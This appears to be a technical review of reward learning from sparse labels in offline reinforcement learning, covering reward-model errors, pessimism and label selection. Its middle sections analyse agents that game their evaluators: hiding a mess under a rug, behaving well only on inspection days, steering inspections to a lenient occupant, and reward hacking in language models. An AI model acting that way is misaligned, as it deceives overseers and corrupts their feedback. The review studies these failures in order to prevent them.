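In the feeding task, the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. Let x be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres. Moving from x = 10 to x = 5 is an improvement by either measure. Moving from x = 0 to x = −10 takes the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, which increases the distance but still lowers x. In most episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree.

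This failure involves both coverage and generalisation. The data covered little behaviour behind the head, but a model whose only position feature was distance to the mouth would have scored that region correctly without any labels from it.

For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. The policies improved greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features left in. Accuracy on comparisons rose only slightly. Across several experiments, this accuracy predicted policy quality poorly, and some models with more than 99 per cent accuracy still produced bad policies. Removing irrelevant features is easy in a simulator whose designers wrote the reward function, but a team working from camera images generally can't list them.

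### Small average error, large regret

An accurate reward model can still lead to a bad policy, because accuracy is an average over the data and a policy can concentrate on the few cases where the model is wrong.

Suppose a robot can go left or right, and there are 100 labelled episodes. In 99 of them it goes left, and the true and predicted rewards are both 0.5. In the other it goes right, and the true reward is 0 but the predicted reward is 1. The mean squared error is only 1/100 = 0.01, but a policy that maximises the predicted reward always goes right, so it gets a true reward of 0 per episode instead of the 0.5 it would get by going left. With 10,000 labelled episodes and still only one to the right, the error would be 0.0001, and the policy would still get 0.5 less per episode.

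Chance alone can produce such an error. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a case in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If the log contains ten of these inferior actions once each, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them received a reward of 1. Picking the action with the highest average reward in the log then selects one whose expected reward is only 0.25. The paper also proves that for any log of at least 500 samples there is a task in which the best action makes up over 90 per cent of the data and this rule still falls short of the best action's expected reward by almost 0.3 on average.

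*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that having many samples of a good action doesn't help if a rarely sampled action looks better by luck. A model fitted to comparisons can fail in the same way. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a linear problem with four actions in which maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, whatever the sample size.

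#### When a low error is enough

The left-right example extends to longer tasks. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the limit on the model's average absolute error over the data. Suppose the steps taken by some bad policy together make up less than a fraction ε of the data, and the reward model predicts 1 on these steps and the exact reward on all others. Its average error is below ε, yet the bad policy gets the highest possible predicted reward at every step. If all episodes have the same length, no policy can score higher, so training may well produce the bad one.

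Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't rule this out, because the condition depends on proportions of the data. In a large task, there may be no dataset that rules it out. If more than 1/ε bad policies have no steps in common, the steps of at least one must make up less than a fraction ε of the data. When ε is 0.01, 101 such policies are enough.

A guarantee in the other direction requires every possible step to make up at least some share p of the data. An average error of ε then limits the error on any single step to ε/p. Over an episode of T steps, the model can underrate the best policy by at most Tε/p and overrate the trained policy by the same amount, so the regret is at most 2Tε/p. In the left-right example, T is 1 and p is 0.01, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the model's actual 0.01. For a robot that works from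 camera images, p is practically zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for general tasks, a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. They also prove that for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which a model with that error can produce a policy with high regret. They find similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a method developers of language models commonly use.

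The theorems describe worst cases. They show that a bad reward model can pass a test of average error, but not how often fitting produces one. The experiments of Tien and colleagues suggest that this isn't rare, and in the arm experiments of Konyushkova and colleagues the reward model's accuracy was only loosely related to the policy's return. Error on the steps the trained policy takes is more relevant than error on the original labels, but measuring it requires a trained policy. It also misses cases where the reward model scores a good action too low and the policy therefore never takes it.

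### Environments without a reward

So far the labelled and unlabelled episodes could have come from the same office. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* studies the harder problem in which some environments have a reward and others don't. It assumes that the reward function is the same everywhere and that both groups of environments come from one distribution. The experiments were more demanding than that, since the unlabelled environments generally covered a wider range of conditions:

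- A point robot had to get around an obstacle of height 0.2 in the labelled environment and 0.5 in the unlabelled one, without observing the height.
- A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, with a maximum mass 100 times larger in the unlabelled environments.
- A simulated running robot had to jump a wall of 0.2 metres in the labelled environment and 0.5 metres in the unlabelled one.

The simplest method is to train a policy where the reward is available and hope that it works elsewhere. Reward regression instead fits a model to the labelled rewards and trains a policy on its predictions in the unlabelled environments. The paper's own method, semi-supervised skill generalisation (S3G), also uses the unlabelled episodes to fit the reward model:

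1. Train a policy on the true reward in the labelled environments, with an incentive to keep its behaviour varied, and record its episodes as demonstrations.
2. Run a second policy in the unlabelled environments.
3. Refit the reward model so that the demonstrations score highly compared with the new episodes.
4. Train the second policy on the new scores, and return to step 2.

The model assigns each episode a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the episode's total score, and is fitted to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, this lowers the scores of other episodes. If the second policy finds behaviour that the model scores too highly, the next round includes that behaviour in the comparison and tends to lower its score. Regression lacks this correction because its reward model learns only from the labelled environments.

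The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs, for a range of conditions that includes both groups. The last column is for policies that had the true reward everywhere.

| Task | Policy from labelled environments | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

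Regression did worse than reusing the original policy on two of these tasks. Compared with training on the true reward, it lost 7 points on the obstacle task, 20 on the arm and 13 on the jump. Much of its poor result on the obstacle task has a cause other than wrong predictions, since even training on the true reward reached only 36 per cent there. The cause is probably that the true reward gives too little guidance on how to get around a tall obstacle.

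S3G did better than training on the true reward on two tasks, presumably because its rewards changed as the policy improved, which can make learning easier. On a fourth task, where the arm had to find its target in an image, S3G succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the original policy and 100 per cent for training on the true reward.

These results support using unlabelled episodes to fit the reward model as well as to train the policy. They are weaker evidence that S3G learned the right reward, because it infers the reward from the first policy's behaviour and does not directly use the reward labels at that stage. If the first policy regularly did something irrelevant in the labelled environments, S3G could reward the same behaviour elsewhere.

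### A score on the screen and a mess under the rug

In the Atari test that the 2016 survey suggested, a reward model could learn from a few labels that an increase in the displayed score means a reward. It could then use the displayed score to infer the rewards for millions of unlabelled frames.

In one variation, the agent can alter the displayed score without changing the real one. Every label from ordinary play then fits both the hypothesis that the reward follows the display and the hypothesis that it follows the real score. The first is easier to learn from images. If the reward model learned it, a policy trained on that model would alter the display, and the model would score the result as excellent play. A label on a single altered frame would contradict the first hypothesis, provided the model's input shows that the agent altered the display.

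Other variations test whether the agent can acquire a proxy and learn its limits. It might have to pause the game to see its score, or learn which sounds accompany points and which accompany losses. If it has no display, it might ask a few questions, such as how many points it got for destroying a particular enemy ship.

The office version replaces the displayed score with the occupant's reaction. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug, the occupant looks pleased, but a detailed inspection would find the mess. The survey concluded that a robot trained with reliable but infrequent inspections would avoid hiding messes, because hiding them breaks the link between the occupant's reaction and the real reward. It also suggested that such training may encourage communication and transparency, since the agent would have an incentive to gather as much easily obtained feedback as possible about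 whether an inspection would go well.

### Whether sparse evaluation encourages transparency

Rare inspections alone don't discourage a robot from hiding a mess. Suppose a clean room earns a reward of 1, the effort of cleaning subtracts 0.1, and hiding the mess takes no effort. An evaluator inspects the room on 1 per cent of evenings and gives a hidden mess 0. On the other evenings, the occupant's pleased look counts as a reward of 1. Cleaning then earns 0.9 and hiding earns 0.99 on average, so the robot should hide the mess.

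The result changes if a reward model learns from the inspections that hiding is worth 0 and applies this to the uninspected evenings. Hiding then earns 0 everywhere, while cleaning still earns 0.9. The argument for transparency therefore depends on generalisation, and it needs four premises:

1. The evaluation is right wherever the evaluator gives one.
2. The agent can't tell which episodes the evaluator will judge.
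3. The labels include episodes in which the proxy and the true reward differ.
4. The team refits the reward model when such episodes appear, and its predictions change accordingly.

#### Is the evaluation right?

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They prove that if the true reward and the errors can be anything, no policy can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. In the proof, they pair every reward function with its opposite and choose errors that make the observed reward the same for both. Without further information, the robot can't know whether the reward for showering is false or the reward for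 everything else is.

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough to prevent high regret if the agent can only observe a state's reward while it is in that state, because it can't check a corrupt state's high reward against observations from other states. Everitt and colleagues construct tasks with at most two corrupt states in which an agent has nearly the worst possible regret, even though it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one.

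In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an evaluator can judge a situation while the agent is somewhere else. For example, the evaluator could review a recording of the shower once the robot is back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most one state is corrupt, observations from three states are enough, because at least two will be correct and agree. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

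This supports the first premise well when the errors come from faulty sensors. Everitt and colleagues note that mistakes by the evaluator probably need different assumptions. An evaluator who never looks under the rug will approve a hidden mess from every vantage point, and each approval trains the model to score hiding a mess as highly as cleaning it. The theorem also assumes that the reward of every state is observable from somewhere, so it gives no guarantee about states the model has to score by generalising.

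#### Can the agent tell when it will be judged?

The second premise is easiest to satisfy with a fixed log. If the team chooses which episodes to label after the robot has finished them, nothing the robot saw during those episodes could have revealed which ones would be labelled.

Generalising beyond the labels is harder during deployment. If the evaluator always comes on Fridays, a policy could clean on Fridays and hide the mess on other days. Every label would then correctly record a clean room, and no number of Friday inspections would reveal the problem. The reward model might still penalise hiding if it had learned about it earlier.

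This premise is also in some tension with letting the agent request its own labels. A policy that controls the requests can leave out the evenings when it hid something. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training will make requests on such evenings rarer if they lead to a lower reward. Choosing the episodes by a rule that the policy doesn't control avoids this.

#### Do the labels show the proxy failing?

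If the robot hides a mess on 1 per cent of evenings, 50 randomly chosen inspections have a 61 per cent chance of missing every case. If it hides one on 10 per cent of evenings, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. Random inspections are therefore likely to catch the failure only after the robot has started hiding messes often. That may be acceptable for dust under a rug, but not where a single failure does serious damage.

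A large number of labels doesn't guarantee that they include the right cases, as the feeding task showed.

The inputs to the reward model also have to show the difference. Suppose the model sees only a photograph of the finished room, and 5 of 50 inspected evenings had a mess hidden under the rug. The photographs look the same, so the prediction that minimises squared error is 0.9 for both kinds of evening. After subtracting a penalty for effort, cleaning is worth 0.8 and hiding is worth 0.9. More inspections would lower both predictions equally, so cleaning would never become the better choice. A video of the robot lifting the rug would let the model distinguish the two kinds of evening.

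#### Does refitting correct the model?

A team that freezes the reward model before training the policy can't use what it learns later to improve the model. Cabi and colleagues refitted theirs after annotating the episodes in which policies had exploited it. But adding a counterexample to the labels doesn't guarantee that refitting will correct the model. If one of 50 labelled episodes shows a hidden mess, and the model scores that episode wrongly and the rest correctly, the mean squared error is only 0.02. As in the left-right example, a team that checks only the average error could easily accept the model. Giving the counterexample more weight or collecting more episodes like it would help.

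Refitting may also let the agent influence its own reward. According to *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, when an agent can influence the reward function it is learning, it can treat human feedback as something to optimise. Suppose that one occupant is strict and another lenient, and that the robot affects which of them inspects the room. If training rewards the robot for its scores after the next refit, the robot can raise those scores by steering the inspection towards the lenient occupant. To prevent this, the paper requires the learning process to be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the learned reward function depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. Training each policy on a fixed set of scores removes the direct incentive to plan for the next refit, although a policy may still affect later labels by accident.

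#### From not hiding to communicating

If all four premises hold, the robot has a reason not to hide a mess that the evaluator can find. The claim that it will seek feedback is stronger. Suppose the robot has a 70 per cent chance of passing an inspection, and passing has a payoff of 1. Asking "is the room clean?" reduces the payoff by 0.05, and cleaning again after a "no" reduces it by 0.1 and always succeeds. If the answers are accurate, asking raises the expected payoff from 0.70 to 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.92. Hiding messes would make a "yes" less informative, so the robot would lose some of this benefit.

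The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned when a "yes" is reliable. If it instead gives any "yes" a high score, the policy gets just as much reward for asking someone who never looks at the floor.

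## Scoring cautiously where the predictor is unsure

A reward model gives every step in the log a number, even a step unlike anything the evaluator labelled, for which the number may be little better than a guess. With a fixed log, the designer can decide before training how to score such steps. Three rules are available:

- **Raw prediction.** Use the reward model's output unchanged.
- **Lowest reward.** Fit no reward model, and give every unlabelled step the lowest reward possible in the task, usually 0. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this unlabelled data sharing (UDS).
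- **Penalised prediction.** Lower each prediction in proportion to the model's uncertainty. Hu and colleagues call their version provable data sharing (PDS).

The labelled steps keep their true rewards under all three rules.

### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

To measure the uncertainty of a neural network, Hu and colleagues fit several networks to the same labels. Such a group is an *ensemble*. Its members tend to agree on steps that resemble the labelled ones and to disagree elsewhere. The penalised score of a step is

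max(mean − k × spread, 0),

where the mean and the spread (standard deviation) are those of the networks' predictions, and k sets the amount of caution. If three networks predict 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the spread is 0.29. The score is then about 0.31 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 3. Setting k to 0 gives the average raw prediction. As k grows, every step on which the networks disagree at all eventually scores 0, so UDS is the limit of large k.

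In their experiments, Hu and colleagues used ten networks and replaced the mean with the lowest of the ten predictions. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.5 spreads below the mean, so this version is cautious even when k is 0. A formula then set k for each dataset:

k = 25 × max(m − m′, 0) / |m|,

where m is the average predicted reward on the labelled steps and m′ is the average on the unlabelled ones. If m is 0.5 and m′ is 0.4, k is 5. If the unlabelled steps appear better than the labelled ones, k is 0. The extra penalty therefore disappears when the labels show only poor behaviour and the model predicts that the rest of the log is better, although the model is also extrapolating in that case.

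Researchers disagree about what the spread measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as measuring what a model doesn't know because its data are limited, rather than randomness in the environment. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), an ensemble's variance can combine the two, and earlier work has interpreted the same kind of penalty in both ways. The difference matters because more labels can remove ignorance but not randomness. A penalty for randomness would discourage a step with a variable reward even if the model knew the average reward exactly.

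The networks can give similar scores and all be wrong. If all ten have learned to detect dark patches instead of dirt, they will all score a pale carpet covered in white powder as clean. The spread will be close to zero, so the penalty will leave the wrong score almost unchanged.

### Why overestimates do more harm

Suppose half the steps in a log involve emptying bins, with a true reward of 0.8, and half involve hiding rubbish, with a true reward of 0.4. If the reward model underestimates emptying bins at 0.6 but scores hiding rubbish correctly, the trained policy still empties bins and earns 0.8. If the model overestimates hiding rubbish at 0.9 but scores emptying bins correctly, the policy hides rubbish and earns 0.4.

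An underestimate can also change the choice. If emptying bins scores only 0.3, the policy hides rubbish. But when all the errors are underestimates, there is a limit to the damage:

1. The trained policy's true return is at least as high as its predicted return.
2. Its predicted return is at least as high as the predicted return of the best policy, because training chose the policy with the highest predicted return.
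3. Its regret is therefore at most the total amount by which the scores underrate the best policy.

In the example, the scores underrate the best policy by 0.5, and the regret of 0.4 is within that limit. Only errors on the best policy's steps affect the limit. Overestimates have no such limit, because the trained policy can choose an overrated step that the best policy never takes. The argument assumes that training finds the policy with the highest predicted return, so it doesn't cover errors from limited knowledge of where actions lead.

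Yu and colleagues express the same asymmetry in a formula. The harm from wrong rewards is proportional to the sum, over all steps, of

(frequency in the log − frequency under the trained policy) × (true reward − assigned reward).

The first bracket is negative for the steps that training makes more frequent. If those steps are underrated, the product is negative and the harm falls, because the policy is better than its scores suggest. Overrating them makes the product positive, which increases the harm. UDS never overrates a step, but raw prediction sometimes does, and training then favours the overrated steps.

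Penalised prediction is meant to make errors harmless underestimates while keeping some of the information in the predictions. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) shows that, for a linear reward model, with high probability the penalised score is never above the true reward and is at most two penalties below it. It can be two penalties too low because the prediction may already be one penalty too low before the rule subtracts another. An ensemble of neural networks provides no such guarantee.

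### When zero labels work

Giving unlabelled steps a reward of 0 can leave the ranking of the actions unchanged, even when those steps earned more. Suppose vacuuming earns 0.5 per step and emptying bins earns 1, and the evaluator labels a random tenth of the steps of each. The average recorded rewards are then 0.05 and 0.1, so emptying bins still looks twice as good. If the evaluator instead labels every vacuuming step but only a tenth of the bin-emptying steps, the averages are 0.5 and 0.1, and the policy learns to vacuum.

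The first case illustrates one of Yu and colleagues' conditions for UDS to work, which is that the labelled and unlabelled steps have the same distribution. They identify three other favourable cases:

- The labelled episodes are good demonstrations and most of the unlabelled ones are poor. The zeros are then nearly right, and the extra episodes improve coverage.
- The unlabelled episodes are much better than the labelled ones. The zeros are wrong, but an offline method that keeps the policy close to the log benefits from the better behaviour in it.
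- The task is long, with few labels and a great deal of unlabelled data. As in Hu and colleagues' bound, the error from limited data then tends to outweigh the reward bias.

They expect UDS to fail when the labelled behaviour is mediocre and the unlabelled behaviour is no better, or when there is too little unlabelled data to compensate for the bias.

They tested these predictions on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Each log had 10,000 labelled steps and a million unlabelled ones. The steps came from an expert policy, a "medium" policy of intermediate quality or a random one. Scores are averages over ten runs, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

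| Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Labels only | UDS | Reweighted UDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

As expected, UDS did much worse than training on the labelled data alone when the labelled steps were medium and the unlabelled steps were random. It also did worse with expert labelled steps and medium unlabelled steps, but training on the true rewards gave almost the same score as UDS, so wrong rewards can't be the main cause. The amount of unlabelled data mattered too. With random labelled steps and only 10,000 unlabelled expert steps, UDS scored 10.0, while training on the true rewards scored 71.9.

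The reweighted version keeps the zeros but changes how much each unlabelled step counts in training. Yu and colleagues prove that to minimise reward bias alone, a step's frequency should be proportional to

√(frequency in the labelled data × frequency under the trained policy).

This favours steps that are common in both. Because these frequencies are hard to estimate from a log, the experiments used an existing method, conservative data sharing, which compares the estimated long-run value of each unlabelled step with the values of the labelled steps. In the hopper experiments, a step's weight rose from near 0 towards 1 as its estimated value increased, and was 0.5 at the median labelled value. Reweighting improved on plain UDS in every row of the table.

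### Two studies with opposite results

Yu and colleagues found that raw prediction did worse than UDS. The clearest case was AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in a maze. The labels came from ten expert demonstrations, and the log had a million unlabelled steps. Raw prediction scored 0.0 in both a medium and a large maze, while UDS scored 82.7 and 33.1. Training on the labelled data alone scored 17.2 and 0.7, and training with true rewards scored 83.1 and 50.2.

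This setting suits UDS unusually well. The unlabelled episodes went to places other than the goal, so a reward of 0 was nearly always correct and a reward model could add little except false rewards. If it mistook one step in a thousand for the goal, it would add 1,000 false rewards to the log. Yu and colleagues suspect that their reward models had too few labels to generalise, and their results on hopper support this. With medium unlabelled steps, doubling the expert labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the score of raw prediction from 51.7 to 96.7 and that of UDS from 64.4 to 99.2.

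Hu and colleagues got the opposite result on a version of AntMaze with three goals. They divided the log among the goals, either at random or by where each episode ended. For each goal, they kept the true rewards on its share and left the rest unlabelled. The "play" and "diverse" logs are two standard datasets for the same medium-sized maze.

| Log | How it was divided | Raw prediction | UDS | Reweighted UDS | PDS |
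|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | By final position | 26.2 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Play | At random | 27.2 | 19.6 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Diverse | By final position | 20.2 | 8.7 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| Diverse | At random | 42.2 | 9.7 | 40.7 | 42.5 |

Raw prediction beat UDS in every row. PDS had a large lead over the other methods only on the diverse log divided by final position, and reweighted UDS did better than PDS on both play logs.

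The scores of 0.0 and 20 to 42 for raw prediction come from different problems. Yu and colleagues trained their reward models on ten successful demonstrations. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on about a third of the log when they split it at random, including many labelled failures, from which a model can learn what doesn't deserve a reward.

However, the amount of labelled data can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Yu and colleagues also ran the three-goal task in the medium maze with a randomly divided play log. Raw prediction scored 3.8 and UDS 26.5, whereas in Hu and colleagues' study raw prediction scored 27.2 and UDS 19.6. The studies also disagreed on Meta-World, where a robot arm has to open or close a door or a drawer, although both had about 152,000 labelled steps for two of these tasks and 2,000 expert steps for the other two. Yu and colleagues reported average success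 rates of 41 per cent for raw prediction and 56 per cent for UDS. Hu and colleagues measured average return instead, and got 105.5 for raw prediction and 57.2 for UDS.

A likely reason is that the two studies used different policy learners. Yu and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which chooses actions by their estimated value and lowers the estimates for actions outside the log. Hu and colleagues used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values from logged actions only and trains the policy to imitate the better ones. The difference resembles the one between D4PG and CRR in the arm experiments, where CRR, which imitated logged actions, worked better with learned rewards. However, neither AntMaze study changed only the learner, and their reward models also differed. Yu and colleagues trained theirs as classifiers on tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, while Hu and colleagues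 used regression.

The accuracy of the zeros also varied greatly between Meta-World tasks, which the average scores don't show. The door starts closed in episodes recorded for other tasks, so 99.2 per cent of the data borrowed for the door-closing task already counted as successful and nearly all the zeros were wrong. On that task, in Yu and colleagues' experiments, UDS succeeded 12 per cent of the time and raw prediction 99 per cent. For opening the drawer, only 0.1 per cent of the borrowed data was successful, and UDS succeeded 62 per cent of the time and raw prediction 13 per cent. For closing the drawer, over 90 per cent of the borrowed data was successful, but UDS still succeeded almost every time and raw prediction only half the time. The labelled data alone was enough for 99 per cent success on that task.

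### What a high return shows about the rewards

Hu and colleagues also tested PDS on hopper and on walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The table shows the experiments in which the labelled and unlabelled steps differed most in quality. Each log had 50,000 labelled steps and 100,000 unlabelled ones, and each score is the average over five runs.

| Robot | Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | UDS | Raw prediction | PDS | True rewards |
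|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS beat training on true rewards in all four cases. Including six more experiments on these robots with medium data, it won nine of ten and tied one. This means that the learner made poor use of the true rewards, since they define the task and predicted rewards can't describe it better. Yu and colleagues, using CQL with 10,000 random labelled steps and 100,000 unlabelled expert steps, got 96.3 on hopper from true rewards, compared with Hu and colleagues' 40.1 from a similar mixture.

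Two thirds of the steps in Hu and colleagues' mixture came from an expert. A policy could score well on it as long as the predicted rewards favoured the expert's steps over the random ones, even if they were otherwise inaccurate.

#### Good policies from useless rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an offline policy's return depends on the rewards it is trained on. They replaced every reward in standard logs with 0, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. On several of the hopper logs, the resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had recorded the data. Some also did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

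Li and colleagues explain that offline learners are usually *pessimistic*, meaning they assign low value to actions whose consequences aren't in the log. The policy therefore learns to stay among recorded states for as long as possible, even if the rewards are meaningless. They call this tendency a survival instinct. In the hopper logs, an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes usually have higher returns. A policy that stays within the data therefore avoids falling and gets a high return.

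In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recording stopped early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A learner that subtracted a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the log contained an action in a given state, found the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while a learner that imitated the log did not.

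Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can find a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are right or the log is biased in this favourable way. Wrong rewards do matter when the log lacks this bias. Every episode in the logs for halfcheetah, another simulated running robot, has 1,000 steps, so an episode's length doesn't indicate its quality. Policies trained on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation. On hopper and walker2d logs recorded by several policies, training on wrong rewards also gave worse results than training on true ones, because those logs contain many ways to keep going, not all of them good.

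IQL was more robust to wrong rewards than CQL, which failed almost completely on walker2d. This supports the idea that the choice of learner contributed to the disagreement over raw prediction.

Yu and colleagues also separated the quality of the data from the accuracy of its rewards in an experiment on Meta-World. They filtered the borrowed data so that 5, 50 or 90 per cent of it was successful, and gave all of it a reward of 0. The trained policies succeeded 21, 54 and 57 per cent of the time on average. The zeros were most accurate for the data that was 5 per cent successful, but that data produced the worst policies.

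A policy's return is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is accurate, especially on hopper and walker2d. Li and colleagues recommend also training the same learner on wrong rewards for comparison. They summarise the result as

J* / (J* − J),

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J is the lowest return from the three kinds of wrong reward. If J* is 100 and J is 80, the ratio is 5, and a reward model whose policy scores 85 has shown little. If J is 20, the ratio is 1.25, and the same 85 is much better evidence that the predicted rewards contributed something.

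The survival instinct also gives broad coverage a drawback. Li and colleagues point out that a more varied log can let a learner with true rewards find a better policy. But it also leaves more ways to stay within the data, so the policy depends more on the rewards being right. A team with an unreliable reward model may do better with a narrow log of good behaviour. If the log favours the wrong behaviour, the tendency to stay within the data can keep a policy from learning the right behaviour even with true rewards.

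### When caution costs performance

Hu and colleagues tuned raw prediction to check whether their comparison had been fair. They varied network size and training length, and also tried averaging ten networks without a penalty. The table compares the best result from any of these changes with PDS.

| Robot | Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Best raw prediction | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 39.4 | 61.5 |
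| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 39.6 | 77.6 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 101.2 | 105.1 |

The penalty made a large difference when only expert behaviour was labelled and the rest of the log was random. In this case, averaging ten networks without the penalty scored 18.9 on walker2d, while PDS scored 77.6, so the benefit of PDS didn't come just from using ten networks. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because PDS scored only 39.5 in the main results for what appears to be the same experiment. When the unlabelled steps were the better ones, tuned raw prediction did nearly as well as PDS.

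Too much caution can be worse than none. When Hu and colleagues used labelled steps from a random policy and unlabelled steps from an expert, UDS scored 4.3 on hopper and 0.4 on walker2d. UDS kept the rewards on the random steps but gave every expert step a 0, so the rewards favoured the random behaviour. Yu and colleagues reported 95.9 for UDS on hopper, but they used CQL and a log with 100 unlabelled expert steps for each labelled step, compared with two in Hu and colleagues' log.

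*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general drawback of a pessimistic policy, which is that it avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. In online training, an algorithm can instead overestimate the value of uncertain actions, because trying them produces data that correct the estimates. An algorithm training on a fixed log can't collect that data.

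One way to limit the drawbacks of caution is to apply it to fewer estimates. PDS penalises uncertain rewards and then uses a learner that is also pessimistic about actions the log doesn't cover. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowers only the predicted rewards and doesn't separately account for uncertainty about transitions or long-run values. The paper argues that ignoring these uncertainties does less harm as the amount of unlabelled data grows. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' bound if the unlabelled steps cover what a good policy would do.

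*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of language models made *reward hacking* worse when the models later trained online, meaning that they gained more reward by exploiting errors in the reward models. The online rewards came from an ensemble of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. The caution in the offline stage came from a setting that kept the language models close to a reference model. This restricts the policy instead of lowering uncertain scores, so the result doesn't directly apply to PDS.

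With penalised scores, the reward lost through caution depends on k. Suppose the ensemble's mean prediction is 0.5 for vacuuming, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.8 for emptying bins, with a spread of 0.2. With k = 1 the scores are 0.45 and 0.6, so the policy empties bins. With k = 2 both score 0.4, and with k = 3 vacuuming scores 0.35 and emptying bins 0.2, so the policy vacuums. If the mean predictions are right, choosing k = 3 instead of k = 1 loses 0.3 per step. If the true reward for emptying bins is only 0.3, it gains 0.2 per step. Finding out which is the case requires more labels for emptying bins. If those labels confirmed the prediction of 0.8 and reduced its spread to 0.05, emptying bins would score 0.65 even with k = 3.

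## Choosing which data to label

With only two kinds of step, vacuuming and emptying bins, it was obvious which needed more labels. For a log with millions of steps, a team needs a rule for choosing which steps to label. *Active reward learning* methods use the labels collected so far to choose what to label next, with the aim of getting a good policy from as few labels as possible.

### Why uncertainty is not enough

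The simplest rule is uniform sampling, which gives every unlabelled step the same chance of being labelled. It doesn't use a model to choose steps, so a bad model can't skew the selection. But it labels each kind of step in proportion to how common it is, so many labels may go to steps whose rewards the reward model already predicts well.

Uncertainty sampling labels the step where the reward model's uncertainty is highest. In the linear example with 99 labelled steps of vacuuming and none of emptying bins, one label for emptying bins would cut its σ from 1 to 0.71, while another for vacuuming would barely change its σ of 0.1. Uncertainty sampling improves the reward model quickly, but the improvement is only useful if it changes the policy.

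*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and only two routes could be best. Both routes collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. With uncertainty sampling, the robot would ask about all four foods, although it needs ratings for only two.

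A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards of all states, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state. If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward doesn't affect the difference between their returns.

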